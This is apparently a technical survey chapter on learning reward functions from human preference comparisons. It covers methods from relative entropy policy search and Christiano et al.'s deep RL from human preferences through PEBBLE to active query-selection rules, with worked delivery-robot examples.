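$$\prod_k\left[\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb 1(d_k>0)+\frac1n\,\sigma(m\,d_k)\right]$$

The first term gives credit for getting an answer right, however small the lead. The second adds a small credit that rises with the lead, and $m$ sets how steeply it rises. The weighting ensures that getting one more answer right always counts for more than widening the lead on the others. The program draws 100,000 samples of $w$ from the posterior and uses either the most likely one or their average.

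For the policy update, the program estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return it expects from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy afterwards. It then looks for a new policy with a high average $Q$ that stays close to the old one:

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb E_{p}[Q(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of states and actions under the old policy and $p$ is the distribution under the new one. The relative entropy, or KL divergence, measures how different they are. It is zero when they are identical. A further constraint keeps the average state features the same, so the update changes what the agent does in each state and not which states it assumes it will be in. The solution is

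$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ q(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\eta}\right)$$

where $V(s)$ is a baseline for the state. The value of $\eta$ follows from $\varepsilon$: a tighter bound gives a larger $\eta$, which flattens the differences between actions. The method is a version of *relative entropy policy search*.

To see what the bound does, suppose the delivery robot currently picks each of its three routes a third of the time. The reward model still has its starting weights, which give routes A, B and C predicted returns of 2.2, 1.9 and 1.4.

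| Bound $\varepsilon$ | $\eta$ | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change allowed) | infinite | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 46% | 34% | 21% |
| 0.55 | 0.2 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| No bound | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The customer actually prefers B. Without a bound, the robot would drive only A, and the customer would have nothing to compare it with. With a bound of 0.05, the robot drives A more often but still takes B on a third of its trips, so the next comparison can correct the weights.

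In the experiments, a simulated teacher compared trajectories by their true return. The agent generated ten trajectories per round, and the teacher answered two queries in the first round and one in each later round. The program picked the new trajectory with the highest predicted return and had the teacher compare it with the best one so far. On acrobot, a two-link arm that must swing its tip above a line, the median policy scored −211.3 after 15 rounds. An earlier method by Wirth and Fürnkranz scored −385.2 in the same set-up.

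The simple method compared well with the Bayesian one. It was the best or nearly the best in the grid world and on the bicycle, though not on a pendulum task. Each fit took less than 0.1 seconds, compared with 80 to 150 seconds for the sampler. The authors concluded that random exploration is enough if the program controls the size of its updates. However, they tuned $\varepsilon$ by hand on the same tasks, which is easy with a known reward but much harder with a real customer. The teacher also never made a mistake. $\varepsilon$ stayed fixed however uncertain the weights were, and Wirth and colleagues suggested tying it to that uncertainty in later work.

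### Neural networks and short clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) dropped the hand-built features and used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. One process runs the policy and trains it on the predicted reward, a second picks pairs of clips and asks a person to compare them, and a third fits the reward model to the answers. All three run at the same time, so the agent keeps practising while it waits for the person. This design later became the starting point for training language models on human feedback.

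The policy still has to learn from a reward that changes during training. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which update the policy using only its most recent behaviour. On the robot tasks, they also raised the bonus for varied actions to keep the policy from converging before the reward did.

They made several changes to the plain Bradley–Terry fit:

- **Ensemble.** They trained three reward networks, each on its own random resample of the answers, and averaged the predictions. Differences between the three give a rough idea of where the reward model is unsure, which the program used to choose queries.
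- **Normalisation.** Comparisons do not determine the zero point or the scale of the reward, so the program shifted the predictions to an average of zero and gave them a fixed spread. Without this, every refit could change the effective size of the policy's updates.
- **Held-out answers.** Each network left out a fraction $1/e$ of the answers, about 37%, as a check. The program strengthened or weakened the penalty on large weights to keep the loss on these answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.
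- **Random answers.** They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time.

The last change replaces the usual probability with

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=0.9\,\sigma\big(\hat R(\sigma_1)-\hat R(\sigma_2)\big)+0.05$$

where $\hat R$ is the predicted reward summed over a clip. The model now never gives an answer less than a 5% chance, so one slip of the finger can add at most $-\log 0.05$, or about 3, to the loss. Under the plain rule, a wrong answer about two clips 10 points apart adds 10, and the networks would distort a lot of good predictions to reduce it. Knox and colleagues later found no gain in predictive accuracy from a similar constant, but with neural networks the cap also protects the fit.

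In many of the benchmark tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about the goal without anyone answering a question. Christiano and colleagues removed these early endings and blacked out the score in the Atari games. Making every episode equally long also prevents a constant added to every step's reward from changing the best policy.

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
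|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human answers per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Length of each clip | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Runs with human answers | 1 per task | 1 per task |
| Runs with a simulated teacher | 5 per setting | 3 per setting |

Most answers came from contractors, who read a sentence or two about each task and took three to five seconds per query. Their instructions were to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there. This probably pushed them towards choosing by partial return, as the reward model assumes.

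With 700 answers from a simulated teacher, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. With 1,400 answers, they did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it gives credit early for behaviour that usually leads to a high reward later. Atari games were harder, though on BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated answers were enough to match or come close to training on the real score. On Space Invaders and Breakout, the agent improved a lot but did not reach that level.

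On most robot tasks, human answers were between half as useful as simulated ones and equally useful. On the Atari games, agents trained on human answers often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated answers. Contractors' mistakes and disagreements caused some of the loss. Their uneven pace may have contributed too, because answers given in a burst all concern what the agent was doing at that time. On Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

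Training on human answers worked better than training on the simulated teacher's answers for a four-legged robot called Ant and the racing game Enduro. The contractors had instructions to prefer an Ant that was standing upright. In Enduro, they rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, since a random player almost never overtakes one. Both sets of answers gave useful hints that the official reward lacked. But each human result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be luck.

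The authors also taught behaviours with no official reward, answering the queries themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 queries, which took them less than an hour to answer. They estimated that an Atari run cost about \$25 for computing and \$36 for labour at the US minimum wage. Because these costs were already comparable, they saw diminishing returns in further reducing the number of answers.

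### What happens when all the questions come first

Christiano and colleagues made the direct comparison that the early experiments lacked. They compared the full system with a version that collected all its answers at the beginning of training and did not update the reward model after that. Both used the same networks, the same simulated teacher and nearly the same number of answers.

This version performed badly. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and training the policy to maximize that part led to strange behavior. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained player loses points constantly and hardly ever scores, so the reward model probably learned much more about losing than winning from clips taken at the start of training. People had stopped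 answering questions by the time the agent could return every ball.

This is good evidence for interleaving, since the timing of the questions was the main thing that changed. But the experiment tested offline learning under the worst conditions, because the early clips came from a policy that had barely started to learn. A designer who already has recordings of varied and competent behaviour is in a better position. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, had people answer 350 queries about an off-road robot, using clips from trained policies and planners, and froze the reward model before training a new policy. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of trials, against 67.5% without the human reward. But the new policy also received a task reward for reaching the goal, so the frozen model only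 had to refine its behaviour. They did not compare the frozen model with an online version.

The full system of Christiano and colleagues did not spread its questions evenly either. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the answers came from the untrained policy. After $T$ steps of training, the program asked at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{2\times10^6}{T+2\times10^6}$$

which halves the rate after two million steps. The reward model needs to be reasonable from the start, because a policy that trains on a bad one may not recover, but it also needs some answers about later behaviour. On Atari, the program fitted only the latest 3,000 answers, to keep old ones from outweighing the new.

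They changed other parts of the system as well:

- **Scores instead of comparisons.** A simulated teacher gave the true total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much. On Atari, where they had cut every reward down to little more than its sign, neither was consistently better.
- **Single frames instead of clips.** The robots needed many more answers to reach the same level. A longer clip also gives more information per query, though less per frame, and people need a moment to understand any clip at all. The authors settled on the shortest length at which viewing time began to grow in proportion to the clip.
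- **Random queries.** Choosing pairs on which the three networks disagreed did worse than choosing at random on some tasks.

Versions with a single reward network, or without the penalty on large weights, appear in the paper's graphs but get no discussion.

### Reusing old experience

Policy gradient methods are *on-policy*, meaning they learn only from what the current policy has just done. This suits a changing reward, because the program scores each batch with the latest reward model and then discards the batch. *Off-policy* methods store all their experience in a replay buffer and reuse it, so they need far fewer steps. But the buffer also stores the rewards, and in this loop the old rewards come from old reward models.

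Suppose the delivery robot's buffer holds 100 trips on route A and 100 on route B. The program scored 80 trips on each route with the starting weights, and the other 20 on each after the customer had picked B over A twice.

| | Reward with the old weights | Reward with the new weights | Average in the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 2.200 | 1.873 | 2.135 |
| Route B | 1.900 | 2.020 | 1.924 |

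The reward model now ranks B first, as the customer does. A policy that learns from the buffer would still choose A, because most of the stored rewards predate the answers. In longer tasks the damage spreads. *Soft actor-critic*, a widely used off-policy method, trains its value estimate $Q$ by reducing

$$\big(Q(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2$$

on transitions from the buffer, where $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state. An outdated reward at one step therefore distorts the value of that step and of all the steps that lead to it.

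Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, solved this by recomputing every reward in the buffer whenever the reward model changes. This is possible because the buffer contains the states and actions, and the learned reward depends only on those. It takes some computing but no new questions or driving. In the example, A drops to 1.873 on every trip, B rises to 2.020, and the policy can switch. The value estimates are still off at first because they were learned from the old rewards, but each later update moves them in the right direction. Wirth and colleagues had already recomputed the utility of all their stored transitions in 2016. *PEBBLE* applied the same idea to deep networks and measured how much it helped.

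PEBBLE's other addition comes before the first question. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and people find it hard to say which of two twitching robots is better. So the agent first spends 10,000 steps exploring, with a reward of its own for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert$$

Here $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state in the buffer, so a state far from everything seen before earns a high reward. The clips in the first questions then show a wider range of coherent movement. Relabelling also later turns the exploration into training data for the real task.

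Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE mostly with a simulated teacher and averaged the results over ten runs. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. They also rebuilt the system of Christiano and colleagues with a newer on-policy algorithm, PPO. Even with up to 2,100 answers, this version did not reach the level of PPO trained on the true reward. On six robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE again matched soft actor-critic.

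To separate the effects, they tested the contribution of each part of the system on one task, a four-legged walk with 1,400 answers. Relabelling improved performance significantly, and adding the exploration phase made learning faster and the final walk better. Exploration also helped the on-policy system on two of the three locomotion tasks, so its benefit does not depend on the replay buffer. Asking about uncertain pairs worked better than choosing pairs at random on the four-legged walk but made no difference on the two easier tasks. The evidence for relabelling comes from a single task, although the argument for it applies to any off-policy method with a changing reward.

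The authors also trained some robots by answering the queries themselves. A walking robot that had earned a top score on the official reward was hopping on one leg, and 200 queries were enough to get it to use both. They taught a backflip with 50 queries, while Christiano and colleagues had used 900. Each group judged its own backflips, so the comparison is only rough.

PEBBLE has performed less well with outside volunteers. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a test in which five people answered a total of 400 queries about a robot arm opening a window, 20 at a time over the first 200,000 steps. PEBBLE performed poorly in the test with so few answers. A modified version learned faster and succeeded more often by starting from a rough hand-written reward and using the answers to learn a correction to it.

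Most later systems for robots and simulated control keep PEBBLE's structure and change one part of it. Some researchers question the structure itself, because alternating between fitting the reward and training the policy ignores how each affects the other.

### Learning how the world responds

A robot can also drive less during training if it learns to predict the results of its actions. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, first trained a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. Their system, MoP-RL, then uses this model to plan. It simulates many random sequences of actions, scores them with the learned reward, keeps the best, samples new sequences around those, and repeats. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting sequence and plans again.

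The planner's intermediate attempts also serve as queries. The current reward model rates early attempts as poor and later ones as good, so together they give the person a varied choice. If the reward model is wrong, the person sees the resulting behavior before the robot carries it out.

Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE in a simple maze, with 60 simulated answers for each.

| System | Exploratory trajectories | Trajectories while learning the preference | Success |
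|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | 81% |
| PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% |
| MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% |
| MoP-RL with two demonstrations | 1,000 | 18 | 100% |

MoP-RL took 1,000 trajectories to learn the maze's dynamics, but needed far less driving after that. For one user, it drove about three times as much as PEBBLE in total. It can reduce total driving when several people use the same robot, because the dynamics are the same for all of them. Without demonstrations, MoP-RL needs 170 fewer trajectories per person than PEBBLE but 850 more for exploration, so their totals are equal at five users if PEBBLE also reuses its exploration.

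When the agent saw the maze only as an image, MoP-RL succeeded in 25% of trials, or 69% with ten demonstrations, while PEBBLE succeeded in none. The teacher in all these tests was a program that made no mistakes and skipped comparisons between nearly equal options.

Prediction can also improve the reward model directly. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, trained part of PEBBLE's reward network to predict a compressed description of the next state. This part can learn from everything the robot does, whereas the comparisons cover only the few clips the teacher has seen. On a walking task with 50 simulated answers, one version of their method reached 66% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over training. Plain PEBBLE reached 21% with 50 answers and 74% with 500. The first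 version failed completely on two robot-arm tasks. Another version, with a different prediction loss, worked on those tasks but did worse than plain PEBBLE on a four-legged walking task with 50 answers.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* that MoP-RL still makes the person wait through a long loop while the computer works out what to ask. In their system, a person drives a race car in a learned simulator for a few minutes and deliberately goes onto the grass and into other cars. The program cuts this driving into segments, pairs them at random, and asks the person for all the comparisons in one batch. It then plans with the resulting reward model, without asking any more questions.

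The person also says whether a segment was unsafe, and this changes the label. The label might be 1 if the first segment wins because the second was unsafe, and 0.75 if it wins for any other reason. The fit therefore pushes safe and unsafe segments further apart. In tests with real users, driving in the simulator took much less computation than generating the clips automatically, and sometimes gave better results. Using the safety reasons in the labels could make the car noticeably safer.

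This is offline learning, and it works where Christiano and colleagues' offline version failed. A person who understands the task can visit the good, bad and dangerous situations in advance, but an untrained policy can't. Kazantzidis and colleagues still need recordings of earlier driving that include some failures, and a simulator that stays accurate wherever the planner goes. Training the simulator for the harder of their two tracks took 42 hours on a computing cluster.

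### Comparisons that nobody made

Two recent systems keep the Bradley–Terry fit but get their comparisons without showing anyone a pair of clips. The first starts from live ratings like those in GUIDE, an earlier system in which a person watches the agent learn and continuously adjusts a rating between −1 and 1. After five or ten minutes the person leaves, and a network trained to predict their ratings takes over. The problem is that people's standards change. They may praise an agent for wandering at first and mark it down for the same thing later, when they expect it to head for the goal.

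In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) found that people had rated some near-identical moments very differently at different stages of training. Their method assumes that a person's standard stays roughly constant for five seconds, or ten ratings. It compares all 45 pairs of moments within that window and treats the one with the higher rating as preferred. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the range, the pair counts as a tie. The method never compares a rating from the first minute with one from the ninth, so a change of standard between them does no harm.

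People also differ in their preferences, so a second version trains one reward model per person. It averages the models' votes on each pair and uses the result as the label for training a final reward model. A narrow majority gives a label near one half, which trains the final model to score both items in the pair almost equally.

Ji and Chen reused the ratings of 50 people from the GUIDE experiments in a bowling game, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, rather than running a new user study. They continued training from the point at which each person had left. Their single-person version beat GUIDE in all three games with the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, but fell slightly behind in the treasure hunt with all 50. The voting version did best in every game, and beat a reward designed by experts in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Performance dropped when they removed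 either the five-second window or the allowance for ties. Because nobody compared clips directly, the study does not show whether comparisons derived from ratings are as good as ones that people make themselves.

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reuses 100 human comparisons from each of up to three earlier tasks, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. On a new task, PEBBLE's loop runs as usual, except that a program answers the queries. The program represents each new pair by the difference between its two segments, finds earlier pairs with similar differences, and copies their answers. A copied answer gets a low weight in the Bradley–Terry loss if the matching pairs have conflicting answers or if the new pair looks unlike any of them. The robot also starts with the reward model from the earlier tasks.

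In simulation, this method matched and sometimes outperformed PEBBLE given answers derived from the new task's true reward, probably because of the head start. When the earlier answers came from a different robot, success fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. Wang and colleagues measured success by each benchmark's own goal, and drawer and window tasks have much in common by that standard. A person who wants something particular from the new task, such as a window that closes quietly, has no way to tell the robot.

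## Which comparisons should the person be asked to make?

A choice between two behaviours carries at most one bit of information, because there are only two possible answers. A robot's 1,000 stored clips make 499,500 possible pairs, and most would provide very little information. In some pairs the two clips look alike, and in others the answer is easy to predict. *Active* query selection scores each candidate pair and shows the person the highest-scoring one.

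Ideally, the program would plan the whole series of questions in advance, with a different follow-up for each answer. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), who describe a software library for query selection in *APReL*, point out that this problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast way to solve it for a long series. The usual methods are greedy, meaning they pick the best next question without considering later ones.

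### How to score a pair

*Ensemble disagreement*, the rule that Christiano and colleagues used, compares the predictions of several reward models. If model $k$ of $K$ gives the first option a probability $p_k$, and the average of these is $\bar p$, the score is the variance

$$D=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2$$

A pair scores highly when the models make confident but opposite predictions. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) also gets a spread of predictions from one network using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network for each prediction.

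*Volume removal* works with a posterior over the weights $w$. When the person gives answer $q$ to query $Q$, the program multiplies the probability of each $w$ by $P(q\mid Q,w)$, the chance that someone with those weights would answer $q$. Before the program rescales the posterior to add up to 1, some of the probability has gone. The program looks for the pair that removes the most, whichever answer comes back:

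$$\max_Q\ \min_q\ \mathbb E_w\big[1-P(q\mid Q,w)\big]$$

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues brought this rule to reward learning in 2017. The probabilities of the two answers add up to 1, so the highest possible score is one half, and every pair with two equally likely answers gets it. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues showed in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that even a pair of identical trajectories gets this score. The person can only guess between them, so either answer halves the probability of every $w$. Rescaling then restores the original probabilities, so the program learns nothing.

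Pairs that are almost identical have the same problem. Suppose a household robot has learned only that its owner's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal would have it ask whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1, because the answer would split the range in half, but hardly anyone could see the difference. Bıyık and colleagues argue that the rule works in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring pair usually stops at a lower-scoring pair that is more useful.

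*Information gain* measures how much an answer should reduce the program's uncertainty about $w$. The unit is the entropy $H$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome:

$$I(w;q\mid Q)=H(w)-\mathbb E_q\big[H(w\mid q)\big]=H(q\mid Q)-\mathbb E_w\big[H(q\mid w,Q)\big]$$

The two forms are equal because the answer gives as much information about the weights as the weights give about the answer. The first term of the second form is the program's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the person's weights, which is high when the person finds the options hard to tell apart. For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

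Suppose the delivery customer's weights on speed and smoothness are either (3, 1) or (1, 3), with equal probability. With (3, 1), route A is worth 3.2 points and route C 1.6, and with (1, 3) the values are swapped. The customer therefore picks their preferred route of the two with probability $\sigma(1.6)$, or 83%. Before the question is asked, both answers are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. If the weights were known, the uncertainty would be 0.65 bits. The question yields the difference, 0.35 bits, as information about the weights.

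A customer with weights (3, 1) prefers A to B by 0.7 points, and one with weights (1, 3) prefers B to A by 1.1. Overall, the chance that the customer picks A is 46%, so the answer has an entropy of 0.995 bits. If we knew the weights, the answer would still have 0.864 bits of entropy on average, so this question gives only 0.13 bits of information about the weights.

| Pair | Chance of the first route, weights (3, 1) | Chance of the first route, weights (1, 3) | Disagreement | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
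|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 83% | 17% | 0.110 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A and B | 67% | 25% | 0.044 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| B and C | 71% | 38% | 0.028 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| A and A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Volume removal rates the useless question as highly as the best one. Disagreement between two models, one for each set of weights, ranks the pairs in the same order as information gain. The two measures are related, since information gain is close to $D/(2\bar p(1-\bar p)\ln 2)$ when the models differ only slightly. For neural networks, where an exact posterior is infeasible to compute, disagreement can replace information gain and takes less compute, but a handful of networks may all be wrong in the same way.

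### Questions that people can answer

Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal and information gain on four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets. They drew 500,000 random pairs per task and simulated 100 users with random weights. Learning the weights took fewer questions with information gain on all four tasks.

Each participant then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order. Fifteen people answered about the two simulations and 12 about a real robot arm. In all three cases, people found the information-gain questions easier. Volume removal produced several questions whose options people couldn't tell apart. In both simulations, people also preferred the final behaviour learned through information gain.

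This is good evidence against volume removal, but it doesn't show how much information gain improves on random questions. The paper compares information gain and random questions only on how often the simulated users answered wrongly, which was slightly less often with information gain. Letting people answer "about equal" reduced wrong answers further.

The second term in the formula also depends on the choice model. If the program assumes a rationality coefficient of 1 but the customer is much less consistent, with a coefficient of 0.1, the question about A and C yields about 0.005 bits instead of 0.35. A program with the wrong coefficient will misjudge which questions are worth asking.

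A robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking. Each question $Q$ has a threshold $c(Q)$, which can account for the person's time, for example, and the robot stops when no question's gain is above its threshold. If every threshold is 0.1 bits, the delivery robot asks about A and C. If the customer picks A, the probability of (3, 1) rises to 83%, and repeating the question would gain 0.20 bits. A second A brings the probability to 96%. A third question would gain only 0.06 bits, so the robot stops.

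*Asking Easy Questions* also claimed that choosing each question greedily by information gain is guaranteed to come close to the best possible series of questions. Bıyık's thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), says that there is no such guarantee. The guarantee would require the value of a question to shrink after every possible answer, but an unexpected answer can make it grow. If the customer picks A and then C, the two sets of weights are equally likely again, and the next question is worth 0.35 bits, not 0.20.

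### Waiting for the next question

Finding a good question takes time. In another study in the thesis, 15 people trained a robot arm with volume removal, and the program took about 45 seconds to generate each question. Several people complained about the wait. Starting from a demonstration can reduce the number of questions. In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons taught the program as much as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task.

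Programs can also prepare several comparisons at once. The highest-scoring comparisons tend to be nearly identical to one another, so one answer makes the rest redundant. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) tried several ways of keeping a batch varied. One of the best, successive elimination, starts with a larger set of high-scoring comparisons, finds the two most similar, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats until the batch is small enough.

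With simulated answers about a simple linear system, the program learned more per question from batches than from randomly chosen questions, but less than from questions chosen one at a time. Choosing one at a time worked poorly on a moon-landing task and the tossing robot. Batches avoided this problem because the program picked them from questions sampled across the whole range of inputs.

### Learning only what changes the behaviour

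Information gain treats all uncertainty about the weights as equally important. Suppose the delivery robot also doesn't know whether the customer likes it driving through parks (a weight of 2.5) or dislikes it (a weight of −2.5). A question about two simulated drives, identical except that one goes through a park, would yield 0.61 bits, more than the 0.35 bits from comparing A and C. But if none of the three routes to this customer's door goes through a park, the answer makes no difference to the delivery.

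Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer say what matters. The designer chooses a function $f(w,w')$ that measures how well two sets of weights agree, and the program asks

$$\arg\max_Q\ \sum_q \frac{\mathbb E_{w,w'}\big[P(q\mid Q,w)\,P(q\mid Q,w')\,f(w,w')\big]}{\mathbb E_{w}\big[P(q\mid Q,w)\big]}$$

Suppose the person gives answer $q$. The program updates its posterior, draws two sets of weights from it and measures their agreement. The score is the expected agreement, averaged over the possible answers. Bayes' rule turns this into an average over the *current* posterior, so the program can use the same samples of $w$ for every candidate question.

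For the delivery robot, let $f$ be 1 if two sets of weights have the same best route and 0 otherwise. Before any question, two randomly drawn sets of weights have the same best route with probability 0.50. The park question doesn't change this probability, but the question about A and C raises it to $0.83^2+0.17^2$, or about 0.72, so the robot asks about A and C. Information gain is the special case in which $f$ is the log-probability of the weights after the answer.

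An earlier rule by Wilde, Kulić and Smith also focused on decisions. It finds two plausible sets of weights where mistaking one for the other would lead to poor decisions, and shows the person the best behaviour for each. Ellis and colleagues object that this requires an efficient way to find the best behaviour for any reward function, whereas their own formula needs only $f$ and the choice probabilities.

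They tested it on three tasks in which the program learned in one setting and used the reward in another:

- a synthetic problem with 15 features, whose values followed a different distribution in the second setting
- a simulated arm feeding a patient, with questions about one model of arm and a reward meant for another
- judging the writing in Reddit comments, with questions about veterinary advice and a reward meant for philosophy

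A program answered all the questions, and about 95% of its answers agreed with the true reward. The new rule beat information gain on all three tasks, by up to 85%. The tests measured how well the learned reward agreed with the true one, not how well a policy trained on it behaved. They also didn't include random questions. The change of setting favours the new rule, since it uses information about the second setting, which the designer supplies through $f$, and information gain doesn't.

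### When to ask during a task

A robot that is already at work can put off a question until the answer would affect what it does next. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, first train a policy for many possible preferences. This gives a function $Q(s,a;w)$ for the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the person's weights are $w$. During the task, the robot can ask the person to choose between two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The *expected value of information* is how much the answer should improve the best available action:

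$$\text{EVOI}(a_1,a_2)=\sum_{i=1}^{2}P(a_i)\,\max_a \mathbb E_{w\mid a_i}\big[Q(s,a;w)\big]-\max_a \mathbb E_{w}\big[Q(s,a;w)\big]$$

Here $P(a_i)$ is the chance that the person picks $a_i$. The robot asks the question with the highest value, but only if that value is above a threshold.

With the two equally likely sets of weights, the delivery robot's safest choice is B, with an expected return of 2.6. If it asks the customer to compare A and C, it can take whichever route the customer picks, which raises the expected return to 2.93, so the answer is worth 0.33 points. If all three routes start along the same road, the answer is worth nothing until the robot reaches the fork, because it would drive straight on either way.

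The calculation assumes that the weights will be known after the next action, which is too optimistic, and that the robot will ask no more questions on this trip, which is too pessimistic. Myers and colleagues suggest that these errors partly cancel, but they do not prove this.

In one user study, 22 people, each with a preferred speed and lane, trained a simulated car on a crowded motorway. One of the other methods queried them at random times, and another queried them whenever the program was very uncertain about the value of its best action.

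| | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeats of the previous question | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| "Asked at the important decision points" (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The car kept closer to people's preferred speed with slightly fewer questions, though the lane results are too close to tell apart. The uncertainty rule mostly repeated questions. In simulation, the value-of-information rule also did better than both alternatives at driving and at pushing a block with a robot arm. These results all assume that people answer immediately, which is unrealistic in traffic.

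### Designing the situation

So far, the program has chosen among behaviours in a fixed environment. If the fastest route to a customer's door is also the smoothest, comparing sensible routes won't reveal which quality the customer cares about more. A simulator can offer other streets, where one route is faster and the other is smoother. The customer's choice between routes with scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1) would yield 0.47 bits of information about their weights, compared with 0.35 for A and C.

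Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, search for such situations automatically. Their program solves

$$\max_{\theta}\ \max_{\xi_A,\,\xi_B\in\Xi(\theta)} F(\xi_A,\xi_B;\theta)$$

where $\theta$ describes the environment, $\Xi(\theta)$ is the set of trajectories possible in it, and $F$ is the information gain. For each environment, the program does the following:

1. It samples many sets of weights from the posterior and keeps a few that point in very different directions.
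2. It plans the best trajectory for each of these, as if those weights were the true ones.
3. It computes the information gain of every pair of these trajectories and keeps the best pair.

An outer search then uses Bayesian optimisation to pick the next environment to try. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far and chooses environments that look promising or uncertain.

Tung and colleagues simulated ten users on each of three tasks. The program could change the wind in a moon-landing game, the positions of objects on a table that a robot arm reaches across, and the surfaces of streets on a delivery route. The correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.998 in the moon-landing game, 0.979 for the robot arm and 0.906 for the delivery route. A method that explored around its current best guess stalled at about 0.6. Removing either the environment search or the planning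 for different weights worsened the results or slowed the learning.

In the user study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each method. One of the alternatives to CRED picked the most informative pair from random trajectories in random environments. On the table task, the median correlation was 0.97 with CRED and 0.75 with this alternative, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the delivery task, the medians were 0.78 and 0.57, a statistically significant difference. People also found CRED's questions easier. The researchers had told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the arm away from electronics, so the study measures how well people can convey a preference they were given and doesn't test how well the program discovers their own.

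In the simulated delivery task, random trajectories in random environments did almost as well as CRED without any search. These trajectories didn't have to reach the customer, so they covered a wider range of features, but people in the user study found them harder to compare. CRED needs much more computation because it has to plan several trajectories for every environment it considers.

### When random questions do almost as well

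The clearest advantage of active over random selection is in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), where a designer chooses between reward functions rather than behaviours. Active selection did much better, and its lead grew over time. Late in learning, a random question is unlikely to concern the little that remains uncertain.

With neural reward models, the gain depends on the task. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing pairs by disagreement did worse than random choice on some of their tasks. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested PEBBLE on a four-legged walking task, with simulated teachers that made various kinds of mistakes. Choosing pairs by disagreement, or by how close a single model's prediction was to 50%, worked better than uniform random choice, but choosing them to cover as many different behaviours as possible did not.

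The 50% rule has the same weakness as volume removal, since it gives identical clips a perfect score. The uncertainty-based rules got more "equally good" answers from the teacher but still led to better walking. The teacher was a program, though, and a person might get tired of such questions. Asking more questions early or late in training, instead of at a steady rate, made little difference on most tasks.

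The length of the clips can matter more than which clips the program picks. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning from people with conflicting preferences, compared choosing pairs uniformly at random with picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large as needed. Picking uncertain pairs gave a modest gain, but showing longer clips helped considerably more with the same number of questions.

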